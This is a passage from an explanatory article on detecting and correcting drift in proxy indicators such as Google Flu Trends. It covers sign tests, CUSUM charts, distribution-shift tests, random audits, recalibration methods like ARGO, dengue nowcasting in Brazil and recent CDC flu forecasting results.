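The simplest check is a sign test, which counts how often the estimate was too high, not by how much. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. If a sound model is equally likely to be too high or too low each week, and the weeks are independent, the expected number of high weeks is 54, with a standard deviation of √108/2, or 5.2. Google's count is almost nine standard deviations above that, and the probability of so many high weeks by chance is about 1 in 10²¹.

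That probability is far too small, because the weeks weren't independent. Google's errors were autocorrelated, meaning that one week's error helped predict the next week's. *Modeling emergency department visit patterns for infectious disease complaints* describes one way this can happen. Its seasonal model of hospital visits left errors that were nearly independent, except when the seasonal peak came at an unusual time. An early peak produced a run of positive errors.

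Suppose even a sound model's error has the same sign as the previous week's 90% of the time. The standard deviation of the number of high weeks then rises from 5.2 to about 15, so 100 high weeks is only three standard deviations above 54. If the sign repeats 95% of the time, 100 is about two standard deviations above 54. The run is still evidence of bias, but much weaker than the simple test suggests.

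Repeating the sign test every week also creates more chances for a false alarm. Even an unbiased model with independent errors will overestimate for five or more weeks in a row about three times every four years.

### Slope, level and timing

The sign test ignores the size of the errors, and a correlation can be high when the estimates are badly wrong. A more informative check is to fit a straight line to the last 20 weeks or so:

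estimate = level + slope × official rate

An accurate proxy has a level of 0 and a slope of 1. When a change to the search engine made everyone in the invented town search 30% more, the level was 0.3 points and the slope was 1.3. A scare that added the same number of healthy searchers every week would raise the level but leave the slope at 1. In summer the official rate hardly changes, so the slope is uncertain and the level is more useful.

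New York City in 2012–13 shows why the slope matters. Google's second model had an R² of 0.94 there, higher than in any other period that Olson and colleagues examined, but its slope was 2.63. Checking only the correlation would have suggested that the model was working better than ever.

Estimates can also have roughly the right shape but the wrong timing. In the autumn of 2009, the city's R² was 0.51 when Olson and colleagues compared the two series week by week, and 0.89 when they shifted one of them by three weeks.

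Olson and colleagues also dated the start of each epidemic, which they defined as the first of several consecutive weeks above a threshold. The national epidemic of 2012–13 began in the week ending 24 November in the official data, but eight weeks earlier, in the week ending 29 September, in Google's estimates. People may search slightly before they visit a doctor, but an eight-week lead is hard to believe. The estimates had also crossed the threshold eight weeks early the previous winter, so this check could have raised doubts about the model almost a year before its failure became well known. The error would have been less clear at the time, because Olson and colleagues set the threshold using ten years of data, and the start of a mild season like 2011–12 is hard to date.

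Operators should also compare the proxy's errors with those of a baseline model every week. One simple baseline repeats the previous week's official rate. Based on Copeland and colleagues' figures, this would have given errors of 1.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points in the four weeks from 30 December 2012. Google's errors were 4.0, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.2 points.

A useful proxy will sometimes lose to the baseline, so it makes sense to compare average errors over a longer period. It also helps to look separately at weeks when flu is rising fast, because repeating last week's figure works worst then and the proxy can help most. Velichko and Mahmoud compared Covid-19 forecasts with and without searches in 400-day windows, and they point out that neighbouring windows share almost all their data. Fifty bad windows in a row may therefore reflect a single bad month.

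### A running total of errors

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines many small errors into one alarm. First, each week's error (the estimate minus the official rate) is divided by the standard deviation of the errors from a period when the system worked well. The result is the standardised error. The running total, C, starts at zero and changes each week:

C = max(0, previous C + standardised error − 0.5)

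There is an alarm when C goes above 5. In this invented example, the usual standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points:

| Week | Error (points) | Standardised error | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 − 1.0 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | +0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
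| 6 | +1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 + 2.5 − 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | +0.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 6.0 (alarm) |

None of these errors is alarming by itself, since a common rule is to react only to errors of more than three standard deviations. The trouble probably began after week 2, when C was last at zero. The standardised errors have averaged 1.7 since then, which is a rough estimate of the bias. A second total, with the signs of the errors reversed, is used to catch estimates that are too low.

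Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary errors from building up. In a normal period the average error is zero, so the subtraction pulls C back towards zero. If the estimates are too high by one standard deviation, C rises by 0.5 a week on average. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best amount to subtract is half the bias one wants to detect. No other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects a bias of that size faster on average.

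With a steady bias of exactly one standard deviation and no other error, C reaches 5.0 in week 10 and 5.5 in week 11, which raises the alarm. With the six-day reporting delay, the alarm would come near the end of week 12.

Real errors vary, so the delay does too. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of observations before an alarm, assuming that the errors are independent and normally distributed:

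| Size of bias, in standard deviations | Alarm when one error exceeds 3 | CUSUM with alarm above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small biases much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so people often run both charts together, according to the chapter. With weekly data, one false alarm per 465 observations is about one every nine years. Lowering the alarm level from 5 to 4 would catch a bias of one standard deviation in 8.4 weeks instead of 10.4, but false alarms would come about every three years.

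Engineers can speed up detection just after repairing a model, when a failed repair is a particular worry, by starting C at 2.5 instead of zero. The chart then detects a bias of one standard deviation in 6.35 observations on average, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 observations.

The figures for 2012–13 show roughly how a CUSUM could have helped Google. Cook and colleagues put the second model's typical error before the pandemic at 0.5 percentage points. The estimate for the week starting 23 December was 1.83 points too high, or 3.7 standard deviations, which would have raised C from zero to 3.2. The next week's error of 3.97 points would have raised it to 10.6, triggering an alarm on 11 January, nine days before Google's highest estimate was due. This calculation uses revised official figures, and the 0.5 comes partly from data used to build the model,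 so a real chart would have been less certain. But a CUSUM running since 2011 would also have included many earlier overestimates.

Flu models make larger errors in busy weeks, so if such a chart uses a single standard deviation for the whole year, it can miss errors that are small in absolute terms but large in proportion, like Google's 65% overestimate in the first week of 2012. Charting the logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the official rate gives more weight to these errors.

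### When errors persist

The false-alarm rates in the table depend on the errors being independent. Autocorrelated errors come in runs, and a run can push C over the limit even when there is no lasting bias. Seasonal patterns have a similar effect. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports a simulation in which ordinary charts designed to give a false alarm every 400 observations gave one every 100 to 197, because they ignored a seasonal cycle. Charts that adjusted for the cycle gave one about every 400.

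The usual remedy is to model the predictable part of the series and chart the remainder. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* did this for daily clinic visits, using a model that allowed for holidays, the day of the week, the season and up to seven previous days, and a CUSUM that monitored the remainder for outbreaks. The same approach works for the errors of a nowcast.

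Subtracting the carried-over error makes a steady bias harder to see, however. Suppose 70% of each week's error carries over to the next, so the analyst subtracts 0.7 times the previous error before charting. A new bias of one standard deviation appears in full in the first week, but only 0.3 of it remains after the subtraction in each later week. The leftover errors have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standardised bias is 0.3/0.71, or 0.42. This is less than the 0.5 that the chart subtracts, and the alarm would probably take longer than the 38 weeks in the table for a bias of 0.5.

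The analyst can subtract less each week and raise the alarm level to compensate, or chart the original errors with a higher alarm level. With either method, it is still hard to tell a few weeks of persistent error from the start of a permanent bias.

A change in the official figure can also set off an alarm, so an alarm doesn't prove that the proxy is at fault. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, a study of Ross River virus in Western Australia, warns that new surveillance methods can create an apparent change in disease. First-release figures also have errors, so the analyst should recalculate C whenever officials revise them.

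### Without official figures

Flu forecasters wait six days for an official figure, but a lender can wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Until the outcome is known, the lender can only check whether new applications look like the ones used to build the model.

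A common way to detect divergence is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Suppose 80% of 100 past weeks had fewer than 150 searchers, but only 40% of 20 new weeks did, a gap of 0.4. If the weeks were independent, a gap above about 0.33 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so 0.4 counts as a shift. With only ten new weeks, the limit would be about 0.45, and the same gap would not count.

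A model with 45 queries needs 45 such tests, so the limit has to be stricter to allow for chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 45, which gives a limit of about 0.1% for each test.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared methods of this kind on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the images in various ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing one class of object, and counted how often each method noticed. The best method did not compare the images directly. It ran old and new images through a classifier trained on the old ones and compared the classifier's outputs. Its detection rate depended heavily on the size of the shift and the number of new images:

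| Size of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A national flu model receives only 52 new weekly totals a year. Those totals are also autocorrelated, a problem that Rabanser and colleagues left for future work. Testing each region and query separately would provide more data, but their counts tend to rise and fall together, so the data would not be independent.

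A detected shift may also be harmless. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from some angles and showed it the same objects from other angles. The shift test detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of the digits, where the sixes lean slightly differently. In flu, a run of severe winters would set off such a test even if the link between searches and illness had not changed.

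One suggested way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones requires labeling a small amount of new data. A second classifier learns to tell new data from old, and a person labels the new examples that it separates most clearly from the old. If the original model does badly on those, the shift is probably harmful. On image data, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 images in the sample. A flu team could do something similar by paying for a survey only in the weeks that look least like past ones.

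### What the proxy alone cannot reveal

A change in what the proxy means is harder to detect. In the invented town, for example, the severe week and the week of alarming news look identical to anyone who sees only the searches.

An alarm that uses only the proxy goes off when the proxy shows certain patterns. If drift changes what the proxy means but leaves those patterns equally common, the alarm goes off exactly as often with drift as without it. An alarm that goes off by mistake in 5% of normal periods will therefore detect 5% of such drifts, which is no better than chance. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares.

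Solozobov tested this limit on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending company. Four monitors tracked the applications and the model's predictions. When Solozobov changed only the outcomes, so that the same kind of borrower had a different chance of repaying, every monitor's readings stayed exactly the same. This result was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the outcomes, but it shows that such a system cannot detect a change in outcomes alone.

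Monitoring outcomes along with inputs can reveal drift that the inputs alone don't show. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of the image study and also tested five types of artificial data in which only the link between inputs and outcomes changed. Tests of one input at a time missed the change in four types and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data were generated. Tests that examined the inputs and outcomes together detected it in all five. A test that included the outcome but examined each variable separately failed on two types, because the change was in how the variables were related.

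Pullu and colleagues then ran the tests on a table of 137.5 million rows with invented outcomes. When they changed about 5–10% of the outcomes, the best test detected 80% of the affected blocks and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. When they changed less than 0.6%, no test was reliable, so even very large data sets don't guarantee that small drifts will be detected.

Drift often changes the inputs too, so methods that don't use outcomes can still be useful. Tan, Shih and Yang (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use control charts in this way at American Express. A flu scare would probably make weeks with 200 searchers more common, but so would a severe winter. An analyst could see the change without knowing whether the estimates were wrong.

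### What outside information adds

Suppose that four in five of the town's weeks with 200 searchers are severe flu weeks and the rest are scares. News coverage is heavy in 90% of scares and in 30% of severe flu weeks. Emergency visits rise in 80% of severe flu weeks and in 10% of scares. If the two signals are otherwise unrelated, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| What the analyst knows | Probability of severe flu |
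|---|---|
| 200 searchers | 80% |
| 200 searchers, heavy news coverage | 57% |
| 200 searchers, heavy news coverage, normal emergency visits | 23% |
| 200 searchers, heavy news coverage, more emergency visits | 91% |

News stories are easy to count, but heavy coverage alone doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because severe flu also makes the news. A high count is mainly a reason to trust the estimate less until analysts have checked other evidence. They should decide in advance how many stories count as heavy coverage. Cook and colleagues chose which two weeks of 2009 to exclude from their evaluation afterwards, which isn't possible in a live system.

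Emergency visits help more because their faults differ from those of searches. A healthy person who reads about flu may search for it but will seldom go to hospital. According to Olson and colleagues, New York City's health department was already counting emergency visits in 2009 with a delay of about a day, as fast as Google, and its count covered more than 95% of the city's visits. The city could therefore have seen within days that Google's estimates were missing the spring wave.

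Comparing search terms can also reveal divergence. Suppose half of the town's usual 100 searchers type "flu" and half type "fever and cough". In the severe week, both groups double to 100. In the week of alarming news, 150 people type "flu" and only 50 type "fever and cough". The total is 200 in both weeks, but separate estimates of illness from the two terms match in the severe week and differ in the week of alarming news.

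Cook and colleagues found that names for influenza rose from 3% of the search volume in Google's second model before the 2009 pandemic to 11% in the first wave, while specific symptoms fell from 39% to 28%. Google could have seen this change in its own logs without waiting for official figures.

Disagreement between query groups doesn't show which group is accurate. In 2009, the query "symptoms of flu" kept tracking illness while the bronchitis and pneumonia queries fell short, even though an analyst worried about news coverage would have distrusted searches containing the word "flu". The groups could also agree and all be wrong, for example if a new search feature increased searches in every group by the same proportion.

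With more signals, the analyst can combine them statistically. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, used 12 sources of Covid-19 data, including hospital admissions, Google searches and Facebook surveys, to look for outbreaks in American hospital regions. They set every method to give false alarms 5% of the time. With three weeks of data, the four weakest sources typically found fewer than 20% of the outbreaks each. Combining those four improved detection by an average of 50% over the best of them. Combining the three strongest sources added only 2%, but those sources had an advantage because the researchers had also used them to decide when the outbreaks occurred.

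Their method first measures how surprising each source's recent rise is. In a simple version, four sources that are each 1.2 standard deviations above normal have a combined score of (1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2)/√4, or 2.4. No single rise is remarkable, but if the sources are independent, a combined score that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The combined score can hide a faulty proxy, though. One source at 4.8 and three at zero also give a combined score of 2.4. The earlier pattern suggests an outbreak, while this one suggests a problem with one source. Analysts therefore need to look at the individual scores as well as the combined one.

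A small random survey can check the proxy directly. If 6.1% of people are ill, a random sample of 500 has a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. That margin is too wide to judge an estimate of 7% but narrow enough to reject one of 10.6%, provided that most of the people chosen answer.

The survey can also ask people whether they searched for flu that week, to track changes in the share of healthy people who search. In the invented town, about two of the roughly 470 healthy people in the sample would normally say yes, compared with about 14 during the scare that raised the estimate from 6.1% to 10.6%. People may not remember exactly what they typed, but a change that large should still show.

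### When people have a reason to fool the monitor

Someone who wants to manipulate a proxy can also learn how the monitoring works. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods while keeping their transactions looking ordinary. Monitors that examine only the transactions then have nothing to detect. Inspecting the strangest cases won't work either, because the fraudulent ones don't look strange. Rabanser and colleagues say their methods are no defence against a determined attacker.

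Random audits avoid this weakness because nobody can make a record less likely to be chosen. Suppose 5% of a clinic's vaccination records are false. An auditor who checks 60 records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.95. If only 1% are false, the auditor needs to check about 300 records for the same chance. The auditor must compare the records with something the clinic doesn't control, such as patients' accounts.

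Audits can also discourage faking. If a false record earns the clinic £10 and auditors check one record in 50, a fine of more than £500 makes faking unprofitable on average. Audits also help to measure the cost of faking, *c*, on which Hennessy and Goodhart's correction depends. They show how much people inflate their figures on average, and dividing the formula's slope by that amount gives *c*. With a slope of 2 and an average inflation of 0.5, *c* is 4.

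Another defence is to keep a second measure secret from the people being judged. In Texarkana, contractors taught pupils the answers to the test that determined the contractors' pay. A different test of the same subject would have exposed them if they had never seen it. If scores rose by 20 points on the first test but only 5 on the second, most of the 20-point gain probably didn't reflect better knowledge of the subject.

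A withheld measure stays useful only while people can't trace any consequences to it. Once contractors lose money because of the second test, they will try to find out what is on it. The system's operators therefore need to replace such measures from time to time and compare each new one with the old one before relying on it.

### From the pattern of errors to the next check

The pattern of the errors narrows down the possible causes:

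| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates too high by a similar proportion for months | A change to the search engine, or a lasting change in habits | Find when the CUSUM last stood at zero, and look for product changes around that date |
| A large overestimate that grows and fades within weeks | News coverage | Compare "flu" searches with symptom searches, and both with emergency visits |
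| Official rate rises but the estimate barely moves | A new virus, different search words, or an outbreak at an unusual time of year | Make a separate estimate from each group of queries, and ask patients what they searched for |
| Right shape, wrong weeks | Queries that follow the season, or a change in how soon people search | Shift the series by one to four weeks, and compare regions with early and late outbreaks |
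| Errors in both directions, and the baseline now does better | Queries that matched past flu by chance | Test each query on weeks after the model was built |
| Errors begin when clinics or laboratories change their reporting | A fault in the official figure | Compare with hospital admissions, deaths or a random survey |
| New data look unusual but errors are normal | A harmless shift, such as a severe winter | Check accuracy in the most unusual weeks |
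| The proxy improves but audits or withheld measures do not | Manipulation, or effort directed only at the proxy | Audit more records at random, and replace the withheld measure if people may know it |

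## Can a drifting proxy be corrected?

The official figures that show a proxy has drifted can also be used to correct it. The usual method, called recalibration, is to combine the proxy with recent official figures and re-estimate the weight on each as new figures arrive. Google could have done this every week, because the CDC published each week's official rate on the following Friday, the day before Google's estimate for the next week was ready.

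A crude version takes one division and one multiplication. Divide last week's official rate by last week's Google estimate, then multiply this week's estimate by the result. The table applies this to the worst weeks of 2012–13, using the figures that Copeland and colleagues published:

| Week starting | Official rate | Google estimate | Corrected estimate | Previous week's official rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
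| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.62% | 6.07% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 5.45% | 4.65% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 4.52% | 4.33% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 4.03% | 4.52% |

The correction reduces the average error from 5.2 percentage points to 0.8, but repeating the previous week's official rate gives an average error of 0.6. Recalibration would have prevented the large errors of January 2013, but in those four weeks the searches added nothing to what the CDC had already published.

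### How ARGO works

ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", is a more careful version of the same idea. Yang, Santillana and Kou introduced it in 2015. Autoregression means predicting a series from its own past values, and ARGO adds searches to those values:

flu this week = c + *a*₁ × flu last week + *a*₂ × flu two weeks ago + … + *b*₁ × searches for term 1 + *b*₂ × searches for term 2 + … + error

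Including past flu rates keeps the estimate close to recent official figures. Suppose the formula puts a weight of 0.7 on last week's official rate and 0.3 on Google's estimate from searches. For the week of 13 January 2013, that gives 0.7 × 4.33 + 0.3 × 10.56, or 6.2%. This is 1.7 points too high, compared with 6.0 points for Google's estimate alone. Because the search estimate had such a large error, refitting the model reduces its weight further.

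Like Google's later elastic net model, ARGO gives each search term its own weight, so it can rely less on a term that news coverage inflates. The difficulty is that there may be more terms than weeks of data, in which case ordinary regression overfits badly. ARGO therefore uses a penalty called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of the absolute values of the weights

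The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. When the terms are unrelated to each other, LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4, and a weight of 0.08 becomes zero, so the term drops out of the model.

Finally, the model is fitted only to a recent stretch of data, called a moving window, which advances each week. A short window adapts quickly but has little data to learn from. Suppose a change to the search engine permanently raises flu searches by 30%, and the weight on searches is the average ratio of official rate to search estimate over the window. Suppose also that each week's ratio has an independent random error of about 10%:

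| Window | Estimates too high after ten weeks | Random error in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0% | 5.0% |
| 16 weeks | 11% | 2.5% |
| 52 weeks | 24% | 1.4% |

The best window length depends on the kind of drift. A forecaster needs a short window when expecting sudden changes and a long one when the proxy is noisy but stable.

### How much does correction help?

In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) tested a simpler model of this type on 194 weeks of US data, from January 2010 to September 2013. Their baseline model predicted the current ILI rate from past official rates, and a second model also used the current Google Flu Trends estimate. When they fitted both models to the whole period, adding the estimate reduced the average error by 14.4%.

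In an out-of-sample repeat of the test, each week's estimate came from a model fitted only to the weeks before it. The reduction in error ranged from 16.0% with a 32-week window to 52.7% with a 4-week window. The improvement was larger than in the first test, which is unusual because the second test was harder. One likely reason is that a moving window can adjust the weight on searches as they drift, while a single fit to almost four years can't.

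The 52.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline did badly with only four weeks of data. The median errors, in percentage points, show this:

| Window | Official rates only | With Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 |

Adding searches reduced the average error with every window. The 32-week model was the most accurate, though searches reduced its error by the smallest percentage. The test period includes the winter when Google's estimates were far too high, so a badly biased proxy can still be useful if the model keeps re-estimating its weight. However, Preis and Moat used official rates downloaded in December 2013, which included revisions that forecasters would not have had when making their predictions.

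Kandula and Shaman came closer to real conditions by using first-release figures for the current season. They corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past weeks into groups with questions such as "was last week's official rate above 3%?" and predicts the average outcome of the group the new week falls into. The inputs were the three latest official rates and Google's estimates for those weeks and the current week.

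Leaving out 2012–13, the correction cut Google's mean squared error by 44%. By season, the errors were:

| Season | Forecast from official rates only | Google Flu Trends | Corrected Google Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
| 2011–12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013–14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014–15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

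The paper's abstract gives the reduction in 2012–13 as 80%, but the figures in the table imply 89%. Either way, the typical error fell from 2.4 percentage points to about 0.8 or a little more. The correction greatly reduced the error that winter, but a forecast from official rates alone was still more accurate, so the searches weren't worth using. In the other four seasons, the corrected estimates were more accurate than that forecast.

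The random forest itself probably provided part of the protection. Because it averages past outcomes, it can't produce an estimate higher than the highest official rate it has learned from, however extreme the searches are. This limit helps when a record number of searches is a false alarm, but it would make the estimate too low during a record epidemic.

Kandula and Shaman also conclude that their corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first-release figures. Their season-by-season results don't seem to support this, because the first-release figures had the smaller error in four of the five seasons. In the other season, 2011–12, the corrected estimate was only slightly better (0.152 against 0.158). The fairer comparison for a nowcast, though, is with the forecasts from official rates in the table.

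### Do the official figures do all the work?

When a model that combines searches with recent official flu rates does well, most of its accuracy may come from the official rates. Preis and Moat cite Goel and colleagues (2010) and Olson and colleagues, who doubted that searches would add much if the official figures were only a week old. Katsikopoulos and colleagues later went further, with a model that uses only the most recent official flu rate and predicts that this week's rate will be the same.

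Such a model is hard to beat because flu usually changes little from one week to the next. It needs no fitting, so it can't overfit, and changes in how people search don't affect it. Martin and colleagues had already found it far more accurate than the uncorrected Google estimates.

That result counts against relying on searches alone, but the evidence suggests that they modestly improve a forecast that already uses official data. Preis and Moat's baseline used official rates that were only one week old, and adding searches still reduced its errors. In Kandula and Shaman's results, again excluding 2012–13, official rates alone gave a typical error of 0.55 percentage points, and adding searches lowered it to 0.46. Most of the accuracy therefore came from official data, and searches removed about a sixth of the remaining error.

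Searches are most useful because they are timely. Kandula and Shaman treated the corrected search estimate as an extra week of official data and forecast from there. This reduced the mean squared error by 10% for forecasts one week ahead and by 25% for two weeks ahead. They think the larger gain is quite likely due to the later starting point, since a forecast two weeks past the last official figure is only one week past the last search estimate. Using uncorrected Google estimates in the same way gave no clear benefit even in normal seasons, and it made the forecasts much worse in 2012–13.

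Mauricio Santillana, one of ARGO's developers, answered a similar objection about other data sources. He told R&D World that social media and electronic health records had given the team better information than historical patterns alone.

### Choosing terms that drift less

Recalibration corrects a proxy after it has started to drift. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the drift by choosing better search terms. They reasoned that illness and public attention rise at different times in a pandemic, so data from a pandemic should help separate searches that follow illness from searches that follow the news.

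They took 42 flu-related terms and grouped them by the shape of their search volume in the United States between March 2009 and August 2010. The computer program that did the grouping had no information about flu cases. Three groups emerged:

| Group | Pattern during the pandemic | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Nine terms, such as "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment" | Sharp peak in early 2009, then a broader rise | Followed confirmed cases most closely |
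| Terms such as "flu precautions" | One peak in early 2009, then little | Followed news coverage more closely |
| Terms such as "fever" and "sore throat" | Noisy, with the largest peak in late 2009 | Some link to cases, but weak predictors by themselves |

They then used each group to estimate laboratory-confirmed flu between 2010 and 2019. For each of six summers, they fitted a linear formula to the years before it and tested the formula on the years after. The nine terms gave an R² of 0.90 to 0.97. As a check, the team drew 1,000 random sets of nine terms from the full list for each test, and these sets had an average R² of 0.56 to 0.81.

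R² here is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared differences from the average. Unlike the squared correlation that made Google's estimates look good in New York, this R² falls when estimates have the right pattern but the wrong size. It is negative when the model does worse than predicting the average every week.

The nine terms beat the full list of 42 in four of the six tests and tied in one. In the remaining test, which began in the summer of 2018, the full list did better in the linear model, and the nine terms beat only about 60% of the random sets, compared with over 90% in the other five tests. But those five tests overlap, and all of them include the severe winter of 2017–18, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate successes.

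Strikingly, a formula fitted to data from before the summer of 2013 worked in later winters without recalibration. The team named the best group after seeing the results, but a forecaster in 2010 could have picked the same one, because it already had the highest correlation with cases during the pandemic.

LASSO was about as accurate as the nine terms, but the terms it kept changed from one season to the next. Choosing terms by their correlation with cases was also unstable. The best training results came from 34 terms in one season and from "influenza a" alone in another. This instability makes it harder to explain an estimate or to find out why it has gone wrong.

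For Covid-19 the improvement was smaller. Mesquita and colleagues used a version of ARGO with four weeks of past cases, searches up to three weeks old and a 12-week moving window. Its accuracy depended heavily on the dates, with an R² above 0.6 in some windows and below zero in others. Errors rose during the first Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22. As in the study by Marty and colleagues, searches for loss of smell and taste then lost much of their predictive value, while more general searches kept more of theirs.

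### Dengue in Brazil

Searches should be more useful when official figures arrive slowly. Brazil's dengue reports are a good test, because fewer than half of cases reach the national system within a week and no more than three-quarters within four weeks. In *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, Xiao, Soares and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of estimating the current week's cases from March 2024 to January 2025.

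The simplest model with searches was a straight line, cases = μ + β × searches for "dengue". The team refitted it every week to three years of data, leaving out the latest four weeks because their counts were too incomplete. The table shows how often each method had the smallest typical error across 25 states and the Federal District:

| Method | Number of places where it was best |
|---|---|
| Searches only | 12 |
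| InfoDengue, a Brazilian system that models reporting delays | 10 |
| Past cases and searches | 3 |
| Past cases only | 1 |
| Repeat last week's reported count | 0 |

Repeating the last official figure worked well for American flu but badly here, because last week's count was missing at least half of the cases. The searches-only model had a smaller error in 22 of the 26 places. It still depended on official data, because the team needed older case counts to estimate β.

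Surprisingly, combining searches with past cases did worse than using searches alone. Adding searches improved the model based on past cases in 19 of the 26 places, but that model had to project cases four weeks forward from the last data considered reliable, and the projection sometimes failed badly. In the state of Goiás, the combined model's typical error was about 342,000 cases a week, compared with about 3,600 for searches alone. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. InfoDengue also used official data but did much better, probably because it estimated how many cases were still missing from recent weeks instead of discarding those weeks.

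In Rio de Janeiro, officials changed the notification system during the epidemic to make it faster, which altered the meaning of the official figures but not of the searches. InfoDengue's model was based on the old delays and greatly overestimated the number of cases in March and April, while the estimates from searches stayed close. According to Xiao and colleagues, health officials in Rio used the search model when the official data feeds failed.

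### Flu forecasting in 2025–26

In the 2025–26 season, 34 teams sent the CDC forecasts of flu hospital admissions from 53 models. The CDC evaluated the 39 models with at least three-quarters of the required forecasts. Its own ensemble, a median of the submitted forecasts, ranked seventh.

The CDC's score rewards forecasts that give a narrow range and penalises them when the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. In its basic form, the score for a 50% range is the width of the range plus four times the distance by which it missed. If a team predicts 20,000 to 30,000 admissions and there are 34,000, the score is 10,000 + 4 × 4,000, or 26,000. The CDC then divides each model's score by that of a baseline that carries forward the previous week's admissions. Only 12 of the 39 models, including the ensemble, beat this baseline in every jurisdiction, so a model that uses only one data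 point would still be competitive in some states.

In *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, Shamsi (2026) announced that a model Google built with a tool called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) had come first. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) explains that ERA uses a language model to write forecasting programs and a search procedure to keep improving the ones with the best scores. In a test on past Covid-19 data, ERA produced 14 programs that beat the CDC's ensemble.

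Choosing programs by their score on past data carries the same risk as choosing queries by how well they matched past winters. The flu result is better evidence because the forecasts were made before the admissions happened. Google Research (2026) reports that the company submitted them every week from November 2025. But one season is too short to show how much of the first-place finish was due to luck.

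It is unclear whether Google's winning model uses search data, because Google Research's account describes how the team built and tested the forecasts but doesn't list their inputs. A good forecast doesn't need search data. In KJZZ's *This NAU model for predicting flu and other viruses is so effective* (2026), Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University described a competition-winning model that relies on three regularities: a seasonal virus tends to return at the same time each year, nearby states have similar epidemics, and a small season in one state usually means a small season in others.

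The forecasts were least reliable when the trend changed quickly. The CDC's ensemble did not predict the rise in admissions in late December or the fall in mid-January, and both were outside even its 95% ranges. German forecasters had similar trouble a year earlier, according to *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026). Many of their models predicted that hospital admissions for severe respiratory infections would start falling in late January, but admissions peaked in mid-February.

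### What recalibration can't fix

Recalibrating a proxy requires new official figures. In Espírito Santo, the Brazilian state that Xiao and colleagues left out of their comparison, officials stopped reporting dengue cases to the federal government in April 2024. The team's public website kept estimating cases from searches, using the relationship between the two in earlier years. If that relationship had changed, nobody could have measured the error or corrected it.

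The correction also comes late, because the error can't be measured until the official figure is published. If the disturbance is short, a late correction can add a second error. Suppose flu stays at 4% and a one-week news scare doubles the estimate to 8%. A model that uses only last week's ratio will halve its weight on searches just as they return to normal, and will estimate 2% the next week. A longer window makes this second error smaller but spreads it over more weeks. If people are adapting to the published estimates, repeated retraining can make the swings larger.

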